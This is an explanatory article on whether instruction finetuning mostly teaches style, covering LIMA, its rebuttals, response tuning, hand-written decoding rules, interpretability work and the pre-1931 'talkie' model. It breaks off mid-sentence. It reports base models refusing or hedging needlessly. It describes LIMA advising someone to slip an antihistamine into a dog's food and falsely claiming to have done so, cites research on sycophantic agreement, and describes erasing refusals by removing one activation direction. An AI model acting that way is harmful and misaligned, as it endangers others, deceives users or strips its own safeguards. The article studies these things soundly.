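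DaVinci003 is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RL from human feedback. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model that the researchers finetuned on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples.

The 43% against GPT-4 includes ties, and outright wins were much rarer. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, it rated LIMA's response above its own 19% of the time.

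Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half as excellent, and 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Since 43 of the prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format, they added 13 unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. Of the 20 responses to unfamiliar prompts, nine were excellent, seven passed and four failed. When one of these prompts asked LIMA to order a pizza, it gave directions for using the restaurant's website, with a placeholder instead of a link, and explained that it couldn't place the order.

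### Two claims in one hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Under this hypothesis, finetuning the model in the invented example of the small dog would make it more likely to attempt the translation, but no better at translating.

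LIMA adds the corollary that if alignment is mostly about style, a rather small set of examples should be able to tune a model "sufficiently".

Either of these two claims could be true without the other. A base model might have every skill an assistant needs and still require a hundred thousand examples before it used them reliably. A thousand examples might also be enough because they teach something new but narrow. The corollary is also hard to test until someone defines how good a "sufficiently" tuned model has to be.

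### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues finetuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on different sets of examples. ChatGPT graded the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

For diversity, the researchers compared 2,000 Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange examples gave significantly better results, though the researchers acknowledge that the sites differ in other ways. For quality, they compared filtered Stack Exchange answers with unfiltered ones, and filtering raised the grade by half a point. For quantity, they kept doubling the filtered set until it was 16 times as large, and the grades stayed flat.

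ChatGPT, as the grader, was instructed to reserve its top mark for answers that used headings, bullet points or numbered lists to make them easy to read. The quality filter also removed short answers and those written in the first person, so it selected partly for style. When a test rewards layout, scores will naturally level off once the model has learned layout.

Length may also explain some of the gain. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest examples from a public collection of 70,000, with no other curation. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, used as judges, preferred its responses to those of the same model finetuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

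Finetuning on a small set can also work well for tasks with many steps. *LIMI* (2025) reports an average of about 57% on agent tasks after finetuning on 78 curated demonstrations, compared with 40.9% after finetuning on 10,000 examples from another source. The two sets contain different material, so the result shows that the choice of examples can matter more than their number, but adding more examples like the 78 might still help.

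### Thirty dialogues

None of LIMA's thousand training examples had more than one turn. The researchers held ten live conversations with it, and in six of them it had failed to follow a prompt by the third exchange. In one, a user asked what it would do with a time machine and then asked for the answer as a fictional essay. LIMA repeated its previous answer almost word for word before adding anything new.

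The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted twenty more from Stack Exchange comments, and finetuned LLaMA again on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45% to 76%.

LIMA also had trouble when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. After the researchers added six examples with such requirements to the training data, it wrote a marketing plan with all the requested sections, though it had never trained on a marketing plan. The researchers tried only a few prompts of this kind.

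These small additions are better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with GPT-4, because their effect is measured on the same base model, with and without a handful of examples. A model can learn from thirty dialogues that a later turn in a conversation calls for a new answer, but thirty are too few to teach it much about the subjects discussed in those turns.

### Weak points in the evidence

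The crowd workers had to imagine owning a super-intelligent assistant and pick the answer that satisfied them best, which measures general helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues ran no test with fixed right answers, such as mathematics or programming, so workers could prefer a fluent answer that was wrong.

LIMA also differed from the models it was compared with in more than the number of demonstrations. DaVinci003 started from a different base model. Alpaca started from the same base model as LIMA, but its examples differed in quality as well as number.

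The test prompts weren't fully independent of the training data either, because the group that wrote them had "significant contact" with the group that wrote the training prompts. The researchers acknowledge that shared assumptions are visible in the data.

A thousand examples were too few to make LIMA safe. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. One user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and claimed to have used it on dogs before. Forum members write like this, and the filter against first-person answers was meant to exclude such writing.

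### Tasks that keep improving

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the corollary on tasks that a program or a model can mark against a right answer or a fixed rule. They finetuned Llama and Mistral base models on sets of increasing size, starting from 100 examples. In each case the score P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

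P = a × D^(1/b)

A smaller b means that extra data helps more. For Llama 3 8B, their fitted values of b give these gains:

| Task | b | Relative gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.7 | 35% |
| Two-step factual questions (SubQA) | 7.8 | 34% |
| Instructions, trained on detailed requests | 11.9 | 21% |
| Instructions, trained on everyday questions | 21.1 | 12% |
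| Programming | 23.4 | 10% |

In mathematics, where a is 19.5, the fitted score is 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500, so performance clearly kept improving beyond a thousand examples. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. The table doesn't divide neatly into style and skill, because programming, a skill, gained least.

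To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors were mostly gone after 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept decreasing up to the largest training sets. At a quick look, a model trained on 100 examples would seem to have learned the task because it set out its working correctly.

They also showed that preference judgments can favour a much less accurate model. They finetuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's thousand examples or a thousand GSM8K solutions, and tested both versions on GSM8K. The LIMA version got 14.7% right and the GSM8K version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the instructions from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA version's response 84.4% of the time and the other's 0.24%. On the two-step factual questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model, so preference judgments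 sometimes agree with accuracy, but they can't replace a test of it.

The rebuttal is strong against the corollary but weaker against the hypothesis itself. A rising score shows that more examples help, but the model might only be learning to use an existing skill more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also found evidence that finetuning can add some knowledge. When they finetuned models on 100 news events from after Llama 3's pretraining, accuracy on questions that required a further reasoning step beyond the news rose from 12% to 37%. If the model had first trained on two-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

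Industry practice has also gone against the corollary. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can greatly improve a model's chat scores but do less for harder skills. He puts the rough norm for instruction tuning at about a million prompts. He still thinks finetuning mostly draws out what the base model already has.

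### A thousand examples, many times over

Raghavendra and colleagues trained for three epochs at every dataset size, so models trained on more examples also got more weight updates. Some of the benefit they attribute to more data may have come from longer training.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) varied the number of distinct examples while holding the number of updates at 51,200. The examples were long worked solutions. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on difficult mathematics and science questions after one pass through 51,200 examples, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600.

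Much of the difference came from whether the models finished their responses. Models trained for one epoch ended only 24% of their responses before the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and a response that never ends has no final answer to mark. This supports Zhou and colleagues, since stopping is a matter of format. It also suggests that the 15 epochs in their recipe mattered, and that the LIMA version in the GSM8K comparison, which was trained for only three epochs, may have been undertrained.

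More data still helped when its source was good. With 16 epochs of training on solutions from an 8-billion-weight model, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. The same increase had almost no effect on accuracy when the solutions came from a model with 0.6 billion weights. Surprisingly, training on solutions that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as training on correct ones, perhaps because the wrong ones came from harder problems.

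The number of examples a model needs also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions by DeepSeek's R1 and tested the finetuned model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

| Examples | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 82.5% | 11.5% |
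| 1,000 | 93.4% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 52.1% |

On the four hardest problems, every version scored close to zero. Selecting examples carefully helped less than adding more. A model finetuned on a thousand examples picked for their similarity to the hard test problems scored about five points higher than one finetuned on a random thousand, while one finetuned on a random 2,000 scored ten points higher.

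Success on the medium problems is partly guaranteed by definition, because Sun and colleagues classed problems as medium if models with small finetuning sets usually solved them. The starting model had also already been through instruction training, so the table can't show what a thousand examples do for a base model. The most useful result is that, given 32 tries at each problem, the models finetuned on a thousand examples solved between 80% and 90% of the problems at least once, though their average accuracy was only 51% to 59%. They could already solve most of the problems after a thousand examples, and further data made them do so reliably, which fits the hypothesis but contradicts the corollary.

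### How much finetuning adds

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) count bits instead of examples. They define a task's complexity, for a given model and target score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score using that model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis then means that short programs using the model are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without it.

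No one can compute the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short ones, which give an upper limit on its length. They compressed prompts and examples with the model itself, so the number of bits each token takes is roughly its next-token penalty, calculated with log₂ instead of ln.

With no adaptation, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Even with compression, 545 bytes is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must have learned nearly all of this skill in pretraining.

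Higher scores cost far more. The much smaller SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After the usual finetuning and RL, anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. (The developers' training data had included GSM8K examples, which may account for part of this.)

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the rebuttal's power law is compatible with their version of the hypothesis, since gaining the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. That is reasonable, but it means a developer can no longer conclude from their version that a thousand examples are enough.

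*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) looked for the change inside the network by adjusting only a base model's output layer. This was enough to match a finetuned model on safety and toxicity, but not on mathematics or TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model can have a skill that can't be read from its last layer alone.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared models token by token. A base model and its instruction-tuned version differ less and less on the next token as a response goes on. Between a reasoning model and an ordinary one, the share of tokens that differ falls to about 20% and then climbs back to around 30%. Most of the differing tokens are words like "wait" and "perhaps". A "wait" can begin a second check of the working, so what looks like a change of style may well make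 the answer more accurate.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's answers match what it knows. Laubrock trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, on six base models and their finetuned versions. In every model, the probes told true statements containing "not" from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly when asked about such statements, and finetuning and later training repaired their answers. This largely fits the hypothesis, except that the repair depended on weights in the middle layers and so involved more than the choice of format.

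The same training could also make answers worse. The finetuned models were on average worse than the base models at saying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, though probes could separate human from AI texts well. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's finetuning data. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became systematically wrong on chat messages, where it was more likely to answer "AI" for human messages than for AI ones.

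## Three hand-written rules that make a base model follow instructions

LIMA reduced the number of demonstrations. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed other parts of the method to see what would still work. In one experiment they finetuned base models on responses without the instructions, and in another on demonstrations of a single task, such as writing poems. In a third, they skipped training and adjusted a base model's output with three hand-written rules. Almost every version answered ordinary requests far better than the raw base model.

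Hewitt and colleagues used two base models with about 7 billion weights each, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and compared each version with the same base model finetuned normally on LIMA's demonstrations. A language model judged which of two responses was better, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means the two models are equally good. Raw Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of its comparisons. They found that typical base-model output wins a few per cent of comparisons, while models with reasonable responses win more than 10%.

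Their models decoded greedily, always taking the most probable next token. This is a strict test, because a fairly likely response never appears if another is more likely. In the small-dog example, the base model gave the translation a probability of 18%, so greedy decoding would probably never have produced it.

The results would be less surprising if the pretraining text contained chat data. Meta does not guarantee that Llama 2's pretraining text contains none, so the experiments also include OLMo as a check, because its developers did not intentionally include any instruction data.

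### Finetuning on responses alone

For "response tuning", Hewitt and colleagues kept the usual loss and chat template but replaced every instruction in the LIMA data with an empty string. A model can learn from this data what good responses look like, but not which request each one answers. Hewitt recalls in a blog post that he expected a nonsense model and ran the experiment only to make sure that it didn't work. But the response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of comparisons with the normally finetuned one. Against the normally finetuned OLMo, the response-tuned version won 43.7% and the raw model 4.7%.

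Some information about the requests could still have leaked into the training text. The template's markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", so the researchers tried markers with the letters A and B instead. Llama still won 41.8%. About a tenth of LIMA's responses also begin by restating the instruction. After GPT-4 rewrote those responses, OLMo won 43.3%.

The models must therefore have learned to match responses to requests mostly in pretraining. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of demonstrations from the Alpaca set and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. Guessing would be right half the time. Raw Llama was right for 80.4% of pairs and the finetuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%, so finetuning had not improved the matching at all. (The test compares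 whole responses, and every extra token lowers a response's probability. A short answer to the wrong request can therefore beat a long answer to the right one, which may explain some of the errors.)

A base model can rank responses this well and still never write one, if it gives other strings a higher probability than any good response. Suppose the request is for a tiramisu recipe, and that response tuning makes every good response 500 times as likely relative to everything else, whether or not it fits the request. With invented starting numbers, the probabilities change like this:

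| Continuation | Base model | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.020 | 0.87 |
| A good response to some other request | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Anything else, such as a request for a cake recipe | 0.979 | 0.09 |

The recipe is 20 times as likely as the misplaced response both before and after training, because training changed only how likely good responses are in general.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran the same experiment on four newer base models, using responses from three datasets. Three students rated the answers to 805 instructions and rejected 95% of the raw Llama 3.1 8B's answers. After response tuning, they accepted 87% to 97%, depending on the dataset, compared with 93% to 99% after normal finetuning.

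The students also compared the two kinds of finetuned model directly. For models trained on the LIMA data, they judged 82% of the comparisons ties, preferring normal finetuning in 13% and response tuning in 5%. GPT-4, which had to pick a winner each time, preferred response tuning in 40%, so a win rate in the forties can mean that people see little difference. When the normally finetuned model won, An and colleagues often found that its format suited the request better, so including instructions in the training data does help somewhat.

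Their experiment with refusals is harder to explain by style. They mixed 100 to 500 refusals into a thousand ordinary responses and again left out the requests. The finetuned models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on the full pairs, though they needed more examples. They also refused harmless requests about as often as those models. A model that had learned only the tone of a refusal would have refused at random. However, each refusal explained which safety policy applied, so the responses carried some information about the kind of request they answered.

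An and colleagues even replaced the responses with 1,000 passages from news articles, and Llama 3.1 8B still learned to answer a range of instructions, in the passages' concise style. GPT-4o had edited the passages for readability and tone, so they may have read a little like an assistant's answers. Prompting gave similar results to finetuning. A base model shown four sample responses without their instructions did about as well as one shown four complete demonstrations.

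### Finetuning on poems, recipes or chess

If response tuning works by teaching a model what good responses look like, training on responses that would be wrong for most requests should fail. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with five such datasets, this time including the inputs. In the poetry set, for example, an input is "Write a poem called" followed by a title, and the response is a poem, often a famous one.

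| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA, responses only | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry, but its results table has that figure for mathematics.)

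When asked how the US states got their names, the poetry-tuned Llama answered in ordinary prose. The recipe-tuned one began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes do, and then gave a fairly coherent answer. The mathematics-tuned model kept GSM8K's style and notation for requests that closely resembled GSM8K problems. On most other requests, the only trace of GSM8K was four hash signs and a number at the end, which is how GSM8K marks a final answer.

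Of the five datasets, only chess failed, with the chess-tuned models answering almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because chess games open with so few different moves. The inputs may also matter, since each chess input consists of the two players' ratings, while inputs in the other four datasets ask for something or at least name it.

Finetuning a base model to do one job therefore doesn't confine it to that job. A model trained only to solve school mathematics may also give general advice, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

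Hewitt says he isn't sure why training on poems should help with recipes. The two kinds of response have little in common except that they follow the request, don't repeat the template and come to an end. Perhaps a base model needs only a few simple changes like these, in which case many kinds of training would make them by accident.

### The three rules

Hewitt and colleagues tested this idea by writing the changes themselves. Their adapter is a tiny language model with no learned weights. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score r, adding up the scores from three rules:

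1. The end-of-response token scores 15 × (length of the response so far) / 250. This makes ending steadily more likely.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score at every step. The angle bracket and vertical bar, which make up the template's markers, score −4, because a base model tends to repeat the template. "I" scores −5 and "should" −6, because Llama often used such words to refuse or hedge for no reason. A few tokens for layout, such as bullets and new lines, score +1, as does the exclamation mark.
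3. Any token already in the response scores −1.5. Hewitt had noticed that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

The adapter turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and the program multiplies them by the base model's probabilities:

P_rules(token) = e^r(token) / Σ e^r

P(token) = P_base(token) × P_rules(token) / Z

Z rescales the products so that they add up to one. The sum in the first formula is the same for every token, so the rescaling cancels it. In effect, each rule multiplies a token's base probability by a fixed factor, which is 0.018 for a score of −4 and 2.7 for a score of +1.

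Suppose the model has written 50 tokens of the tiramisu recipe and has just finished a sentence. The end token now scores 15 × 50 / 250 = 3, a factor of about 20. With invented base probabilities, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Base probability | Score | Factor | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle bracket (starts a new turn) | 0.400 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
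| "The" (already used) | 0.350 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.078 | 0.28 |
| "Serve" (new word) | 0.150 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.54 |
| "I" | 0.098 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| End of response | 0.002 | +3 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.15 |

The base model alone would have written the angle bracket and then generated another request, but with the rules it continues the recipe with "Serve". If the same base probabilities occurred after 100 tokens, the end token's factor would be about 400, its final probability would be 0.77, and the response would stop.

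With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its normally finetuned version, slightly more than after training on the best single task. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate, to 10.4% without the rule for ending responses, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fifteen token scores. The ending rule had the largest effect, which fits the earlier finding that much of the benefit of repeated finetuning came from models learning to finish their responses.

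The rules contain nothing about recipes or any other subject, so the content of a good answer has to come from the base model. They do depend slightly on the request, because the repetition penalty in the code printed with the paper also covers the words of the instruction, although the text mentions only the response. This also discourages the model from copying the request.

### What a 24% win rate leaves unexplained

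Even with the rules, Llama lost about three comparisons in four to a modest model with 7 billion weights, finetuned on about a thousand demonstrations. Hewitt and colleagues print three of Llama's answers, not selected for quality, and consider only one really good, an explanation of kickball. Asked how the US states got their names, Llama described the country's size and population and then the first European settlers, which is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question.

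Training on responses alone gave a win rate 19 points higher than the rules did, so finetuning must also make changes that these rules don't, some of which probably depend on context. The rules penalise "I" as heavily in a personal letter as in a needless refusal, while a finetuned network can treat the two differently. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response. More than a fifth must still change, and it can take a lot of skill to know which ones. They compare this to a weak chess program that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves but has no simple way to find the other 5%.

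The win rate may also somewhat overstate how well the rules work. The researchers adjusted the scores by hand using 56 practice instructions, and the bonus for bullets and new lines could have raised the judge's ratings without making the answers more correct. They tested the rules only on Llama, so the OLMo experiments confirm the results for response tuning and single tasks but not for the adapter.

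Hewitt answers "Probably not" when asked whether a model learns these rules from training on a single task. The adapter shows that simple changes can be enough for some instruction following. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which changes finetuning makes.

### What finetuning changes inside the network

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a method between the hand-written rules and full finetuning. The method leaves all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trains only a few vectors, which are added to the network's activations at each layer. The vectors contain at most 276,000 numbers, compared with the model's 4 billion weights, and are the same for every prompt.

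With these additions, the base model behaved much like an assistant. In 25 short test conversations, its scores approached those of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model. It struggled most with ending its turns, especially in long or repetitive conversations. More training data didn't fix this, and vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at ending turns than those trained on fewer. The author suspects that including the user's turns in the loss contributed to the problem.

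Other researchers have compared base models with their finetuned versions to see whether finetuning creates new mechanisms. They often look at attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identifies the heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most when the model agrees with a user's opinion. Seven of the finetuned model's ten strongest heads in the early layers were also among the base model's ten strongest there, as were nine of the ten in the late layers. But the early heads had more than twice as much effect after finetuning (0.116, up from 0.051).

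In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pretraining. In three model families, finetuning preserved the small group of attention heads that resolves such conflicts but changed the outcome. Finetuned models rejected a brief false statement far more often than base models did, but the difference disappeared when the same claim came in a coherent passage with evidence for it.

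Finetuning also affects repetition, which the third rule handles crudely. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning changes models' processing of repeated words from automatic to more controlled.

The evidence on tool use is less clear. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a request and a list of tools. The base version of Gemma 3 4B wrote the right tool's name only 3% of the time. But when the researchers compared the network's internal activity with its average activity on other requests for each tool, they could identify the right tool 75% of the time. As with the ranking result, the base model appears to have the answer but usually doesn't write it.

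However, a small text encoder that saw only the request did slightly better, at 81%, so the network's activity may reflect what the request is about rather than any choice of tool. Wu and colleagues also wrote the opening of the tool call for the model, in case its only trouble was starting the format, but Gemma did no better. By contrast, Qwen 3 4B's base model named the right tool 58% of the time without help and 80% with the opening supplied.

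Several studies have looked at which layers change. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap* (a different Zhou from LIMA's lead author), worked out what each layer would predict as the next token if the network stopped there, and measured how far this was from the model's final prediction:

gap at layer l = Σ P_l(token) × log[P_l(token) / P_final(token)]

The gap is zero once a layer has reached the final prediction. In all six model pairs, the finetuned version reached its final prediction at a later layer than the base version did. The difference remained when Zhou compared only predictions that the two versions made with similar confidence.

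Zhou then replaced the feed-forward blocks in the late layers of the finetuned Gemma 3 4B with the base model's. On prompts that tested the manner of an assistant, a judge preferred the intact model 94.7% of the time. The swap lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and raised accuracy on reasoning problems from 85.0% to 92.5%. In this model, the late layers seem to matter much more for behaving like an assistant than for knowing things. Zhou chose Gemma because the late layers had the largest effect there, so the contrast may be smaller in other models.

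How much finetuning appears to change a network also depends on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) finetuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The network's raw activity before and after finetuning had a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. But when Chopra used sparse autoencoders to split the activity into features, similarity in a late layer fell as low as 0.56. The starting model had already been through instruction training, so the experiment can't show how a base model becomes an assistant, but it suggests caution about claims that finetuning leaves a network nearly unchanged.

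Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found the largest differences near the output. In the biggest model they studied, OLMo 2 32B, the base and finetuned versions were almost identical up to about the last eight layers. But finetuning only the top fifth of the layers in OLMo 2 1B gave a score of 13.5% on school mathematics, compared with 19% from training every layer. In the 7-billion-weight model, training only a fifth of the layers, away from both ends, gave 37.5%, compared with 28% from training every layer. Hewitt's rules act only on the output, after the last layer. This can be enough to make a base model answer a request, but these results suggest that getting better at mathematics requires changes deeper in the network.

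## Talkie: a chat model built from text printed before 1931

Pretraining and chat training were separate for GPT-3. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though, its answers have spread across the web, and many developers now deliberately include instruction data in pretraining. Researchers who experiment on base models usually assume the two stages are separate, but a recent base model that answers a question politely may be continuing a chatbot transcript much like those in its training text. Its politeness is therefore weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary writing. Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo in their experiments for this reason.

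In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) pretrained a model called talkie only on English text from before 1931. They then used as little modern material as they could to teach it to hold a conversation.

### Chat data in modern pretraining

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, lists synthetic "SFT-style" data among the 16 categories of its pretraining text, with separate parts for general, scientific and programming tasks. Other developers also use NVIDIA's data, and *EngGPT2* (2026) describes adding one of its collections to improve instruction following. DeepSeek and Qwen models generated much of that collection, including multiple-choice questions with step-by-step solutions.

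The pretraining data in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) include about 337 billion tokens from the same collection. Repetition raises this to nearly 1.6 trillion tokens, which is about 7% of the pretraining total and about 2.5 million times as much text as InstructGPT's demonstrations contained.

According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), if only about 1% of the samples in the later part of pretraining are instruction data, developers need significantly less instruction tuning afterwards.

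A developer that adds no synthetic text can still train on other models' outputs, because web pages contain them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compare davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air. They could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs.

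### Base models that refuse requests

Refusals show how hard it is to interpret a recent base model's behaviour. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests.

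Two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. Qwen's base model also worked without trouble in its chat version's template. As a commenter pointed out, the report on its successor, Qwen2, lists instruction data as part of pretraining.

Meta trained the other base model, LLaMA 1 7B, on web pages collected before ChatGPT existed. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Kissane and colleagues almost eliminated the refusals of the Gemma and Qwen base models by removing a single direction from the network's activity, which they found by comparing average activity on harmful and harmless requests. The same method failed in LLaMA, so its refusals may have worked differently. Chatbot transcripts in the training data of Gemma and Qwen could explain the difference, but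 LLaMA was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering.

A follow-up test in the post's comments used Pythia 12B, another base model pretrained on text that predates ChatGPT. With plain labels for the user and the assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though often by replying that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Text from before ChatGPT evidently contains enough for a model to infer that an assistant might decline.

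*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a related result about the assistant's character as a whole. Its researchers found a direction in the activity of two finetuned models that corresponds to the Assistant, and added it to the matching base models. The base models then tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of human. The researchers suggest that the assistant inherits mostly from such characters and becomes an AI later, during finetuning. Both base models were trained on recent text, but if the suggestion is right, text containing no chatbots might still supply most of what a chatbot needs.

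### A corpus that ends in 1930

Talkie has 13 billion weights and was pretrained on 260 billion tokens of text from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

All of this text had to be transcribed from paper, usually by software that makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Cleaning the text with simple rules raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

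The researchers trained a twin model on web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation, to separate the effect of the old text from that of the model's design. Talkie did about as well as the twin on language understanding and numeracy, but worse on average across standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The researchers report no chat version of the twin, so their results don't show how much web text helps a model learn to converse.

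Some later text also got into talkie's corpus, despite a filter for anachronistic phrases. This can happen when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a modern introduction. An earlier version with 7 billion weights could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations.

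Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to measure the leak by asking talkie's chat version about 1,025 events from after its cutoff. For 0.9% of them, it gave some correct information that wasn't in the question, but none of those answers also had the right year. They traced leaks in their own historical model, TypewriterLM, to series such as the journal of the US House of Representatives. Their filter had dated a volume that mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to 1789, the year the series began.

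This leakage is a serious problem for testing whether talkie can predict the future. It matters less for conversation, because a model can't learn how a chatbot answers from a modern preface or a volume of congressional records. Chatbot transcripts would matter, but they seem unlikely to have leaked into a corpus of scanned print.

### From etiquette manuals to conversation

Ordinary demonstrations would have taught the model modern facts and style, along with "expectations of what a chat assistant ought to be like". Levine and colleagues therefore took their first demonstrations from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The books included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914).

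Books like these are fairly easy to convert because they already separate a topic from the text about it. A recipe's title can become a request for the dish, with the method as the response, and a definition can answer a question about a word. The responses are then period writing that already exists, so nobody has to write them, as OpenAI's contractors did for their model. The researchers finetuned talkie on these pairs in a simple chat format.

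They publish no separate test of the model at this point, but its average rating for instruction following was 2.0 out of 5 when the next stage began, so it was still poor at carrying out requests. A likely reason is that reference books cover only some of the things people ask for. An encyclopedia explains subjects but has no examples of summarising a document a reader supplies or answering a follow-up question.

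The researchers then generated prompts for these missing tasks, including summaries, direct requests for information and conversations with several turns. Talkie wrote responses, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its usual loss on a pair of responses is

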